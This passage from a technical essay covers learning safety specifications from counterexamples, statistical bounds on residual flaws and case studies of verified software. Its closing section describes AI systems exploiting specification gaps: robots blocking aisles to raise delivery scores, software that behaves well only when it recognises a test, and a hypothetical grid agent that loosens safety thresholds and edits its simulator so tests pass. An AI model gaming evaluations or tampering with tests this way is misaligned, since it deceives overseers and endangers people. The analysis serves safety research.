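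A loop may also need far more examples than the teaching dimension, which assumes that a teacher who knows the answer chooses the examples. Jha and Seshia prove that choosing questions to minimize the number needed is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every class.

### Infinite candidate classes

A loop over a finite class of candidates must end if every round permanently eliminates at least one. A regression set ensures this, because it stops the loop from returning to a candidate that an earlier verdict ruled out.

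If the class is infinite, eliminating one candidate per round may leave infinitely many. Suppose a robot may wait in an aisle for up to $t$ minutes, where $t$ can be any whole number, or for as long as it likes. The specifiers judge a wait of 1 minute, then 2, 4, 8 and so on. If they intend a limit, they will eventually reject a wait and can then find the limit by binary search. If they intend no limit, they will accept every wait, but they can never confirm "no limit", even if it was their first guess, because a limit longer than every wait judged so far would fit the same verdicts.

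In the model of learning that E. Mark Gold published in 1967, a learner sees an endless stream of examples and can revise its guess at a hidden set after each one. It succeeds, identifying the set "in the limit", if its guess is right after finitely many examples and never changes again. As Jha and Seshia note, the learner doesn't have to recognise that it has converged, so this kind of success isn't much use to someone who has to decide by a deadline whether a robot may start work.

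Gold also found that accepted examples alone are often not enough. Suppose the specifiers see only waits that people have accepted. If they always guess that the limit is the longest wait so far, they will never reach "no limit", even when that is correct. If they guess "no limit" when there is one, no accepted wait will reveal the mistake. Logs of uneventful shifts have this problem because they contain no rejected behaviour.

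Jha and Seshia ask which infinite classes a loop can identify in the limit with different kinds of counterexample:

- A search that returns the smallest counterexample can identify exactly the same classes as one that returns any counterexample. The learner can recover the smallest one by asking about smaller behaviours in turn. This result says nothing about speed, and in the distance example, the smallest distance was the least helpful counterexample.
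- A search that returns only counterexamples below a fixed size can identify fewer classes. If the specifiers simulate waits of up to 60 minutes, a limit of 90 minutes looks the same as no limit.
- Some searches return only counterexamples smaller than an example people have already accepted. Engineers do something like this when they look for bugs by altering runs that went well. In the aisle, every unacceptable wait is longer than every acceptable one, so this search finds nothing.

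(Jha and Seshia's proofs about the two restricted searches use simpler families of limits, which a learner could identify from accepted examples alone. Adding a candidate like "no limit" repairs the proofs.)

Even the results for unrestricted counterexamples assume that the search finds nothing only when the candidate specification permits no wrong behavior. A real search for flaws relative to intent is closer to the restricted cases because it stops at some run length or number of robots.

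Limited memory changes one of these comparisons. If a learner can't store its examples, the third kind of search lets it identify some classes that it can't identify with unrestricted counterexamples. That search returns a behaviour only if someone has already accepted a larger one, so its answers give the learner information about examples it has forgotten. A loop with unlimited memory gains nothing from this, because it can look up its old verdicts.

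### Twenty yes/no features

Most specifications have to cover more than one distance. Suppose each situation in which the robot might drive fast is a combination of 20 yes/no features, such as whether a person is near, the floor is wet or the robot is carrying a pallet. This gives $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, situations.

If the specification may forbid any subset of these situations, the specifiers can't infer the verdict on one situation from the verdicts on others, so they need 1,048,576 verdicts to identify their intent exactly. At one verdict a minute, a person working eight hours a day and 250 days a year would finish in almost nine years.

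This quantifies the requisite-variety objection, that a simple specification can't handle a varied world. A verdict has two possible values, so $n$ verdicts can distinguish at most $2^n$ candidates. Singling out one of $N$ candidates by verdicts alone therefore takes at least $\log_2 N$ verdicts in the worst case. If a specification can treat every situation separately, $N$ here is $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$, and people have to judge all 1,048,576 situations.

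The objection is weaker when the candidate class has structure. Suppose a few rules determine which situations to forbid, where each rule lists features that together make fast driving unacceptable, and adding a feature never makes an unacceptable situation acceptable. Angluin gives an algorithm for classes like this.

1. Start with no rules, and search for a permitted situation that the specifiers reject.
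2. Remove one feature from that situation and ask for a verdict on what is left. If the specifiers still reject it, leave the feature out. If they accept it, put the feature back. Do this for every feature in the situation.
3. Add the remaining features as a rule, and search again.

Suppose the search finds the robot driving fast towards a person who has a solid object behind them, on a wet floor, during the night shift. The specifiers would still reject this by day and on a dry floor, so they leave the time of day and the wet floor out of the rule. They would accept it if the robot were driving away, or if the person had room to step back, so they keep the robot's direction and the object behind the person. The resulting rule is about trapping people, and it covers walls as well as racks.

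With $m$ rules and $n$ features, the algorithm needs at most $mn$ verdicts and $m + 1$ equivalence queries. For five rules and 20 features, that is 100 verdicts and six queries, whereas checking every combination of features would take 1,048,576 verdicts. There isn't much room to improve on this. About $2^{93}$ specifications have exactly five such rules, so a method that uses only verdicts cannot guarantee finding the right one with fewer than 93.

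A teacher could use even fewer examples. For a single rule that mentions $r$ of the $n$ features, *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* gives the teaching dimension as $\min(r+2,\, n+1)$, a formula from Goldman and Kearns. For a rule that mentions three of the 20 features, the teacher needs five examples: two unacceptable situations that have only those three features in common, and three acceptable situations, each missing a different one of the three.

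Answering the six equivalence queries is harder than giving the 100 verdicts, because the search has to find a flaw for each of the first five and establish for the sixth that none is left. If the search misses the fifth flaw, the loop stops with four rules and the specifiers believe they have finished. Angluin also shows that verdicts are a poor substitute for the search. For one class with 20 features and 11 rules, any learner that receives no counterexamples may need at least 1,023 queries, while her algorithm needs at most 220 verdicts and 12 equivalence queries.

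Another of her algorithms starts with a specification that is too strict and loosens it. Suppose every rule forbids a combination of at most two features, each either present or absent. The loop starts with all such rules in force, so the specification permits nothing. Whenever the specifiers accept a situation that the specification forbids, the loop deletes every rule that forbids it. With 20 features, this takes at most $(2 \times 20 + 1)^2 = 1{,}681$ rounds. As long as such rules can express the intent and the verdicts are right, the specification is never too permissive. Excess strictness is also easy to notice, because people complain when a robot refuses to move. With three features per rule, the bound rises to 68,921 rounds.

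Both algorithms need fewer verdicts because they assume something about the intent, and that assumption can be false. Sounding a horn makes fast driving safer around people on foot, but it may startle someone on a ladder. A rule that lists only features that make things worse can't represent both effects.

Asking the questions can also be difficult. In Angluin's example of X-rays of possible tumours, it may be hard to produce a realistic image with exactly the features the learner wants to ask about. A warehouse simulator makes this easier, but step 2 could still produce a question about a person who is standing on a ladder but has no ladder nearby.

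### An intent the class doesn't contain

Angluin assumes that the learner's language can express the hidden set. She calls the choice of language crucial to success but leaves it outside the scope of her paper.

Suppose the specifiers want a minimum distance of 400 centimetres for an empty robot and 600 for a loaded one, because a loaded robot takes longer to stop. If they judge runs at 500 centimetres, they accept the empty robot's and reject the loaded robot's. No candidate fits both verdicts, because each candidate sets a single distance. This contradiction is useful because it shows that the specification language cannot express what they want.

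However, they may never see it. If every run in the halving procedure shows an empty robot, the loop will settle on 400 after ten correct verdicts. The specification will then permit a loaded robot to drive fast 5 metres from a person.

Once the specifiers notice the problem, they can add the load to the language and look for two distances. This raises the number of candidates from 1,024 to 1,048,576, but they need only 20 verdicts, ten for each distance. Or they can keep the simple language and choose a distance of 600. An empty robot will then slow down earlier than necessary, so $S$ will never equal $I$, but the rule is safe enough.

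Making the language richer every time can increase the number of verdicts needed. If the specification may treat every situation separately, each new yes/no feature doubles that number. With Angluin's rules, each new feature adds at most one verdict per rule.

### Wrong verdicts

Jha and Seshia assume that the oracle answers every query correctly, and Angluin's algorithms need the same assumption. Without it, a single wrong answer can make halving converge on the wrong rule. With $d = 400$, the second question is whether the robot may drive fast at 256 centimetres. If the specifier mistakenly accepts this, every remaining candidate is 256 or lower, so the specifier correctly rejects the next eight runs and the loop settles on 256. The rule is then 144 centimetres too permissive, and none of the later verdicts contradicts the mistake.

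If each verdict has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. Majority votes raise this to about 93% with three judges per question and nearly 99% with five. The number of judges needed rises steeply when they are only slightly better than guessing. If each is wrong 40% of the time, about 145 judges have to vote on each question to reach 93%.

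If the specifiers know that at most one verdict is wrong, they can ask every question twice, and a third time when the verdicts differ. This takes at most 21 verdicts. No method can guarantee finding the distance in fewer than 14. Over $n$ questions, each distance can produce $n + 1$ sequences of verdicts, one with no mistake and $n$ with a single mistake. All these sequences have to be different, so $1{,}024\,(n+1)$ can't exceed $2^n$, and the smallest $n$ that satisfies this is 14.

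The two examples a teacher would use also provide an easy check. When the loop settles on 256 centimetres, the specifiers can look again at the runs at 256 and 255. If 256 is correct, they should accept the first and reject the second. If they misjudged the run at 256 the first time, the second look will expose the mistake unless they repeat it.

For sufficient safety, a wrong acceptance is much worse than a wrong rejection, so the specifiers can require three judges to agree before they accept a behaviour. If each judge errs independently 5% of the time, all three wrongly accept a bad run about once in 8,000 times, but at least one rejects a good run about 14% of the time.

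All these remedies work only if errors are independent. Angluin warns that errors may instead reflect "some consistent ignorance or bias of the informant". Suppose the specifiers judge runs from a video shot with a wide-angle lens, which makes people look further from the robot than they are. They accept fast driving at 300 centimetres or more from a person, though on the warehouse floor they would reject anything under 400. The loop settles on 300, and repeating the questions or adding judges who watch the same video produces the same answer.

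In that case, the loop has converged on what the judges approve on video. The record of verdicts would look the same if it had converged on $I$, so the specifiers can discover the difference only by getting a different kind of evidence, such as by watching some of the runs in person.

### An intent that changes

The last assumption to drop is that $I$ is fixed. After a near miss, the specifiers might decide to raise the minimum distance from 400 centimetres to 500. If they have already accepted a run at 450, a loop that treats that verdict as final will reject the new rule. They need to date their verdicts and judge the relevant runs again, which for the distance takes at most ten verdicts.

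Whether the loop can keep up depends on how fast the intent changes and how many verdicts the class requires. Ten verdicts take a few minutes, but judging 1,048,576 situations would take someone nine years. By then, the warehouse will probably have new robots, new managers and a new layout, and the earliest verdicts will be out of date.

If the specifiers have no settled view about a kind of case, the first example they see may decide how they judge the rest. Two teams with the same half-formed intent could therefore converge on different specifications because they saw the same runs in a different order.

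### Conditions for convergence

Sufficient safety needs less than exact convergence under almost every heading.

| | For exact convergence | For sufficient safety |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate class | It contains $I$. | It contains a useful specification that permits nothing in $R$ outside $I$. |
| Number of verdicts | The specifiers can give enough to eliminate every other candidate. | They can stop early and use the strictest remaining candidate. |
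| Search | It finds a flaw whenever one exists. | It finds a behaviour in $R$ that $S$ wrongly permits whenever one exists. |
| Verdicts | They are right, or their errors are independent and rare enough for repetition to correct. | No wrong acceptance survives. Wrong rejections only make the system less useful. |
| Memory | Every revision agrees with all earlier verdicts. | Every revision agrees with all earlier rejections. |
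| Intent | It stays the same until the loop ends. | It may come to accept more, but not less. |

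## What it shows when no new counterexamples appear

A refinement loop usually stops because the search has stopped finding counterexamples. Nobody can confirm that $S$ matches $I$, so the specifiers have to decide how much evidence the lack of new counterexamples provides. Statistical methods can use it to put an upper bound on the chance of a later failure, but only under assumptions that can easily be false for a specification. Verified software offers a check, because people have searched several systems with finished proofs for errors the proofs missed.

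### Three thousand quiet runs

Suppose a run drawn at random from the robot's normal work has a chance $p$ of exposing a flaw in the warehouse rule that nobody has found yet. This chance is the residual flaw rate. If the specifiers draw $n$ runs independently and judge each one, the chance that they find nothing wrong is $(1-p)^n$. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would have given such a quiet search less than a 5% chance. The highest rate left satisfies

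$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, after 3,000 runs without a flaw, the 95% upper bound on the residual flaw rate is about 0.001. If the rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 searches of that length would find no flaws. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.001.

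A bound of one in a thousand is not very reassuring. If the robots make 2,000 runs a day, it still allows two bad runs a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million requires 3 million verdicts, which would take one person 25 working years at one verdict a minute.

The bound also depends on how the specifiers chose the runs. If all 3,000 come from one week, they share a layout and a group of workers, so for a flaw that depends on the layout, the sample is closer to one run than to 3,000. The regression set can't serve as the sample, because the loop has revised the specification until it agrees with every run in that set. That agreement is no evidence about other runs, so each new draft needs to be tested on fresh ones.

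Even fresh runs are weaker evidence if the specifiers keep trying drafts until one passes. Suppose they test 20 drafts, each with a residual flaw rate of 0.001. Each has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 runs by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

If the judges notice a bad run only with probability $q$, the bound becomes $3/(qn)$, so judges who miss half the bad runs double it to 0.002. If the judges are warehouse managers who can't recognise a rack that will sway until it collapses, $q$ is zero for that kind of harm and the rule of three gives no bound.

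The formula doesn't apply to an adversarial search, because the searcher picks cases that look dangerous instead of drawing them at random. Someone who tries 3,000 ways to hurt people with the robot is much more likely to find the pinned worker than someone who watches 3,000 ordinary runs. But if the adversarial searcher finds nothing, the figure of 0.001 doesn't apply to any distribution of cases. Specifiers therefore need adversarial search to find rare flaws and random sampling to estimate how often the remaining ones will matter.

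### Repairing flaws along the way

The rule of three applies when the specification stays unchanged throughout a search that finds no counterexamples. *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) derives a different bound for software, which covers a longer period in which people keep finding and fixing faults.

Take a fault that causes failures at random, at an average rate of $r$ per hour. The chance that it causes none in $t$ hours of testing, and so escapes repair, is $e^{-rt}$. It can cause failures later only if it escapes, so its average contribution to the later failure rate is

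$$r e^{-rt}$$

A fault with a large $r$ almost certainly shows itself during testing, and one with a small $r$ rarely causes trouble afterwards. The worst faults lie in between. Here are three of them after 10,000 hours of testing:

| The fault causes a failure once every | Chance that it escapes | Average later failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 0.005% | 0.05 |
| 10,000 hours | 37% | 37 |
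| 1,000,000 hours | 99% | 1 |

To find the worst rate exactly, differentiate the contribution with respect to $r$. The result is $(1 - rt)e^{-rt}$, which is zero when $r = 1/t$. Putting this rate back in gives a contribution of $1/(et)$, where $e$ is about 2.718. No fault can contribute more, whatever its rate, so $N$ faults together contribute at most

$$\frac{N}{et}$$

With 100 faults and 10,000 hours, the bound is about 0.0037 failures an hour, or one every 272 hours. This is pessimistic, since the bound is reached only if all 100 faults have the worst possible rate. Bishop and Bloomfield estimate that for most realistic software it is too high by less than a factor of ten. The bound is on the average failure rate, so an individual system can fail more often.

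The derivation assumes that people correct every fault as soon as it causes a failure, that a correction doesn't affect the other faults, and that later use resembles the testing. Bishop and Bloomfield examine what happens when these assumptions fail. A bad correction adds a new fault, and its testing time counts only from the correction. If a fault has to cause $d$ failures before anyone corrects it, the bound grows by a factor of $d$. So if specifiers notice only one bad run in four, the bound rises from 0.0037 to about 0.015.

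A change of use weakens this evidence most, because testing time in one kind of use doesn't support a bound for another. In the telephone exchange data that Bishop and Bloomfield examined, the time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the bound. It fell again after long use, apparently because engineers were installing new exchanges with different configurations. Fitting the warehouse robot with an arm would be a similar change. Ten thousand hours without a new counterexample, all run before the arm was fitted, give no bound on how often the missing rule about throwing will matter afterward.

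$N$ is the hardest quantity to supply for a specification. Engineers can estimate the number of faults in a program from its length, or from the number found so far. Bishop and Bloomfield knew that one set of test programs had 31 faults, and elsewhere they assumed that the total was one and a half times the number already found. A specification's length is a poor guide to its number of flaws, because the worst ones are often omissions. The warehouse rule, for example, is one sentence long, and it permits pinning workers, blocking fire exits and throwing pallets.

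### Why later flaws cost more

Both bounds fall only in proportion to $1/t$, so halving them takes twice as much testing. Large programs usually improve no faster than this, even though the chance that any single fault escapes detection falls exponentially. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) explain why in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*. They start from an earlier review of the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems, which found that the chance of a failure on the $t$-th test falls only as $k/t$, for some constant $k$.

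Their explanation is that a large program contains bugs of very different sizes. After some testing, the number of bugs with a rate near $r$ is roughly proportional to $1/r$, which means that there are equally many in each tenfold range of rates. Adding up their contributions gives

$$\int_0^\infty r \cdot \frac{k}{r} \, e^{-rt} \, dr = \frac{k}{t}$$

With $k = 3$, for example, testers find about seven bugs between hour 100 and hour 1,000, and about seven more between hour 1,000 and hour 10,000, a period ten times as long. Brady and colleagues conclude that software needs at least 10,000 hours of testing before anyone can expect it to run for 10,000 hours without a failure.

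Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, found the same pattern in the search for security bugs. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Böhme and Falk fuzzed almost 300 open-source programs with two popular tools, using more than four years of processor time. Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same bugs. But each additional bug found in the same time multiplied the number of machines needed by a constant factor. If that factor is two, finding ten more bugs takes 1,024 times as many machines.

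(Böhme and Falk didn't actually run all those machines. They recorded when each discovery happened and rescaled the times, as if the inputs had arrived faster. Since real machines also lose time coordinating with each other, they expect the true cost to be higher.)

Neither work measured flaws in specifications. The mathematics would still apply if specification flaws also vary widely in how often ordinary behaviour exposes them, which seems likely. For example, a robot drives away from people all day, but a rack probably stands behind someone in the robot's path only occasionally. The search would be harder to scale, though. A fuzzer detects crashes automatically, so a company can double the search by renting more machines. Doubling the search for specification flaws takes twice as many verdicts as well as twice as many runs.

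However, a good repair can remove many flaws at once, as the general rule about trapping people does. The effort required grows exponentially if a search has to find every flaw separately. This is a reason to generalise from each counterexample, and also to expect new ones to stop appearing before every flaw is found.

A search can also stop finding counterexamples because the same people have been looking in the same places. Brady and colleagues report from experience that when a debugging team hands over software it has tested, another tester often finds important bugs quite quickly. The team's results depend on which part of the program it tested, and they give little information about how the rest will behave for a customer. *Empirical analysis and modeling of black-box mutational fuzzing* (2016) models the same effect with data on 363 distinct bugs from 60,000 fuzzing runs. Most bugs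 had a small chance of discovery, which would explain why software companies and attackers tend to find different ones. So before the specifiers stop searching, they should give the rule to someone who hasn't worked on it.

### Counting what appeared only once

Good–Turing estimation, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, approximates the chance that the next run will be of a kind nobody has seen. If the specifiers sort 2,000 randomly drawn runs into kinds, such as "meets a person head-on in an aisle", and 40 kinds appear exactly once, that chance is about 40/2,000, or 2%.

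To see why, let $p_i$ be the chance that a run is of kind $i$. The chance that kind $i$ appears exactly once in $n$ runs is $n p_i (1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by $n$ gives

$$\sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

The chance that a given run is the only one of its kind among $n$ runs is also the chance that a run is of a kind missing from the $n-1$ runs before it. So the share of runs whose kind appeared only once estimates the chance that the next run will be of a new kind.

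The method suits specifications better than counting crashes because it measures undiscovered behaviour, good or bad. If all runs of one kind deserve the same verdict, the specifiers need to judge only one of each, and the 2% estimate is also a limit on the residual flaw rate. But someone has to choose the kinds, and the estimate will be too low if "passes a person at low speed" is a single kind that includes both a harmless pass and a pinned worker. When no kind appears exactly once, the formula gives zero. The rule of three is safer in that case, since 2,000 runs without a new kind are compatible with a chance of up to 0.0015 that the next run shows one.

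### What remained after the proofs

Verified software can still fail. Once the proof is complete, the verifier reports no violation of $S$, so any remaining errors must be in the specification, in code that the proof doesn't cover, or in the tools and assumptions behind the proof.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for all of these in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data on several servers. They read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and checked for bugs known from similar unverified systems. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the thin code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two were in specifications. In more than eight months, they found none in the protocols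 that the systems' developers had set out to prove correct, although mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs.

Several of the shim bugs came from false assumptions about the world. Chapar's algorithm was correct for a network that delivers every message once, but the real servers used a network service that can lose or repeat messages, so a repeated old update could overwrite a newer one. In Verdi, some code generated from a verified function crashed when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because it ran out of a kind of memory that the proof didn't account for. A verifier can't report such failures because they fall outside the proof's assumptions, as someone running does in the warehouse example.

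One of the two specification flaws was in IronFleet, whose specification didn't forbid a server from executing the same request twice. The developers confirmed the gap but said they already knew about it and didn't take the correctness property they had proved to rule this out. They added a comment to the code to clarify this. Fonseca and colleagues, who agreed with the developers about $S$ but not about $I$, still count it as a bug because programs that use such a system generally expect each request to execute at most once.

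The other flaw was in an example program for Chapar. The program checks whether a post about a new photo has appeared and, if it has, should then check for the photo. Instead, it checked for the post again, so the test could never fail.

Neither flaw made the running systems misbehave, because the code did more than the specification required. Unlike a server crash, a specification that is too permissive goes unnoticed until someone writes worse code and the verifier accepts it. Finding only two specification flaws in 16 therefore doesn't show that specifications are the safest part, and even years of trouble-free operation are weak evidence that the specification is right. Fonseca and colleagues also warn against generalising from three systems, and they can't know how many bugs they missed.

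### Two wrong formulas in a cryptographic library

The clearest recent specification flaws come from libcrux, Cryspen's cryptographic library. It implements ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys, which should resist attacks by quantum computers. In February 2026, Cryspen's chief research scientist, Bhargavan, wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that nobody had found a bug in the library's verified code. In response, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reported two errors in the formal specification and one in a proof.

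One error is simple enough to check by hand. ML-KEM's decompression step expands a small number into a larger one by multiplying, dividing and rounding. Rounding correctly requires adding half the divisor before dividing. In the compression step, the divisor is 3,329, and half of it, rounded down, is 1,664. The specification also added 1,664 in the decompression step, where the divisor is a power of two. When the divisor is 2, the specification turns 0 into 832, while the standard requires 0. The specification was both too strict and too permissive, because it rejected the right answer and accepted a wrong one.

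The other error was a missing conversion, so the specification added numbers written in two incompatible forms. Cryspen's actual code was correct in both places.

A proof attempt should therefore have failed and exposed both errors. According to Symbolic Software, nobody saw it fail because the build settings made the verifier accept the relevant proofs without checking them, although the documentation listed them as complete. The errors dated from the first version of the file, 18 months earlier. The false proof step, in which 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit, went undetected for the same reason. The lack of counterexamples was no evidence of correctness here, because the check that could have exposed the errors never ran.

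Symbolic Software was in a public quarrel with Cryspen, which had blocked its account, so its criticism of Cryspen's motives deserves some caution, but anyone can repeat the arithmetic. Symbolic Software's founder later extended the work to 13 vulnerabilities in two Cryspen libraries. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) places nine of them in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four are three wrong specifications and the false proof.

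Bhargavan reports a longer record for an older library, HACL\*, which has 245,000 lines of verified source code. In nine years of use, its developers twice found bugs in the specifications and had to change the code and proofs to match. Users more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified code that the compiler adds. Two known specification flaws in nine years is a good record, but cryptography is a favourable case because public standards define what each algorithm should compute, and a warehouse rule has no such standard to check it against.

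### 105 million attempts

In 2026, AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. For *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the author removed the theorems and had a Claude agent attack the code. Over about 19 hours, the agent's fuzzers ran it 105,823,818 times. They found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found a way to crash the unverified part that reads archive files, and a serious memory error in Lean's own runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs.

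Those runs were not independent draws, because fuzzers build new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code. If they had been, the rule of three would put the chance of a memory error in the verified code below about one in 35 million per run. Even then, the bound wouldn't apply to an attacker's inputs, which won't come from the fuzzers' distribution. The runs are still strong evidence that the code is good, but only for the kind of failure that the tools could recognise.

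The absence of new counterexamples is hardly evidence about the specification. One of the main theorems states that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. Taken alone, this permits a "compressor" that copies its input and saves no space. It also places no requirement on files that the compressor didn't produce, which are the ones an attacker would send. By June 2026, the version on the Lean (2026) website let the caller choose the size limit, but it still covered only compression followed by decompression. The fuzzers would never have reported either gap, because a program that copies its input doesn't crash.

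| Where the problems lay | Specification | Proof | Unverified code | Tools and runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three distributed systems (Fonseca and colleagues) | 2 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| Two cryptographic libraries (Kobeissi) | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| lean-zip | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

These are counts of what people found, and each search was better at finding some things than others. The zero for lean-zip's specification comes from a search that couldn't have found a specification flaw.

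Bugs in the verifier itself are a separate category. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a flaw, found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, that could make Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. Exploiting it required a malicious program running alongside the kernel. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, showed Lean marking a short, bogus proof of the theorem as checked.

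Bugs that let Lean accept a false proof are alarming, but checking the proof with several independently written kernels can catch them. A false proof then passes only if every kernel wrongly accepts it. Extra kernels don't help with specification flaws, because they will all correctly accept a valid proof of a theorem that is too weak.

### What the specifiers can sign

When the warehouse search stops finding counterexamples, the specifiers can truthfully say something like: "After the last change to the rule, we watched 3,000 runs drawn at random from the May shifts and objected to none. In work like May's, we would object to at most about one run in 1,000." They can also list the other checks they tried, who carried them out and which of them could have failed.

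They can't conclude that the rule has no flaws left, however long they searched. They also can't apply the figure to a different warehouse, a robot with an arm, or a system that chooses whichever permitted behaviours suit its goal, because the runs in those cases wouldn't come from the May shifts.

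## How a more capable system changes the problem

Suppose the warehouse gives its robots much more capable planning software, while the robots' hardware, the speed rule and what the specifiers want all stay the same. The rule may no longer be safe enough, because the new software can find behaviours that the old software never would have, it picks the ones that suit its goal, and it may behave differently when someone is testing it.

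### A longer reach

The managers score the software on how many pallets the robots deliver per hour, so slowing down for people lowers the score. The old software planned one trip at a time. The new software plans a whole shift, and it finds that people stop walking in the main aisle if the robots leave pallets across its entrances each morning. The robots can then drive at 2 metres per second all day without breaking the rule. Workers have to take a longer route, and one of the blocked entrances leads to a fire exit.

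This behaviour was always in $S$ but never in $I$. The old robots were physically capable of it, but their software would never have produced it, so it lay outside $R$. Sufficient safety requires $R \cap S \subseteq I$, and the upgrade makes $R$ larger. Fitting a robot with an arm also makes $R$ larger, but that change is easy to notice, while a software update may not look like a reason to re-examine the specification.

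In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) model how quickly an AI system's reach can outgrow the checks on it. They assume that each tool the system can use adds at least one thing to check, and that some pairs of tools add another, because the output of one tool may be the wrong input for the other. If every pair matters, $T$ tools give

$$T + \frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

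things to check, which is 55 for 10 tools and 5,050 for 100. Evaluators who can afford five checks per tool cover 91% of them in the first case and 10% in the second. Coverage falls towards zero unless the budget grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools.

The calculation counts every interaction separately, but one good rule can cover thousands. The rule about trapping people, for example, covers walls as well as racks. Wang and Huang also conclude that the damage grows without bound as coverage falls, but this doesn't follow from their model. In the model, part of the agent's motivation comes from the evaluation, and the rest matches what the designer really wants. An agent that nobody evaluates would therefore divide its effort exactly as the designer wants, so low coverage alone doesn't imply serious harm.

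### Choosing among ten thousand plans

A system that optimises doesn't sample its behaviours at random. Take a residual flaw rate of 0.001, which 3,000 clean runs can't exclude by the rule of three. The new software generates 10,000 candidate plans for a shift, each an independent draw from the distribution that the test runs came from. The chance that at least one of them exploits a flaw is

$$1 - 0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.99995$$

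and on average ten of them do. If such plans score higher than the rest, the software will choose one on almost every shift, even though only one plan in a thousand is bad.

This calculation assumes a flaw rate of 0.001, but the true rate could be much lower, or zero. It also assumes that the plans are independent, which they may not be, since 10,000 slight variations on one plan are closer to a single draw. Most importantly, it assumes that bad plans score higher. Throwing a pallet over a fence delivers nothing, so that plan would not score higher. If scores are unrelated to flaws, the chosen plan is bad one time in a thousand, however many plans the software considers.

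Real cases probably lie in between. In the middle column below, the scores of good and bad plans follow bell curves with the same spread, but the bad plans' average is two standard deviations higher. The table gives the chance that the chosen plan exploits a flaw.

| Plans considered | Scores unrelated to flaws | Bad plans score higher on average | Bad plans always score higher |
|---|---|---|---|
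| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 3% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 30% | 99.995% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 82% | almost 100% |

Software can exploit a flaw without knowing that it is doing so. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that keeping the outputs with high scores can be enough to concentrate a system's behaviour on the evaluator's mistakes. It also cautions that an incomplete score doesn't prove that this must happen.

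One way to predict whether it will happen is to treat a plan's score as its true value plus an error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results on what happens when an optimiser pushes such a score very high. If extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, choosing the highest score remains useful. As extreme errors become more common, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. Extreme errors could easily be the more common kind in the warehouse. Legitimate improvements to planning might deliver only 5% more pallets, because the robots already take sensible routes, while keeping people out of the way might deliver 40% more. The highest scores would then come almost entirely from plans that exploit a flaw.

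Selection also makes narrow repairs less effective. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article from a wiki about AI alignment, warns that if designers penalise a system's preferred plan, its next choice may be the most similar plan that escapes the penalty. If the specifiers forbid leaving pallets at the entrance to an aisle, the robots can park there themselves. Arbital's *Context disaster* adds that a patch may seem to work because it blocks one expression of a tendency, but the tendency can return when the system considers a wider range of options.

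### Behaving well during the test

Specifiers learn little from watching a system in tests if the system can recognise a test. Dalrymple and colleagues give this as a reason why experiments alone can't easily rule out a system that subverts its evaluation, since the system only has to detect some feature unique to the test environment.

The robots might exploit a flaw in one run out of 100 during normal work, but never when the software recognises a test. If it recognises no tests, the chance that 3,000 tests all show no exploit is less than one in a trillion. If it recognises 99% of them, only one test in 10,000 shows the exploit, and there is a 74% chance that none of the 3,000 does. The rule-of-three bound then rises from 0.001 to 0.1, as it does with a judge who misses 99% of bad runs. If the software recognises every test, the tests provide no bound.

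The people in a simulator may walk at a steady pace and never drop anything. Software that developers trained to pass tests in that simulator may have learned to behave well only around people like that, even without a plan to deceive anyone.

A more capable system might also change the test. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then edits the simulator so the tests still pass. Wang and Huang conjecture that beyond some level of capability, agents switch from exploiting gaps in an evaluation to degrading the evaluation itself, but they offer only a partial analysis.

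### Optimising an incomplete objective

The closest formal treatment of repair under this kind of pressure is *Consequences of Misaligned AI* by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021). In their model, the state of the world has $L$ attributes that a person cares about. More of each is better, but limited resources prevent all of them from being high at once. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of these attributes. The robot then changes the world in small steps that increase the objective, for as long as it can.

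Their example is a system that recommends content. The person cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The robot's objective is revenue plus engagement. If it starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and no attribute can fall below zero, optimisation might go like this:

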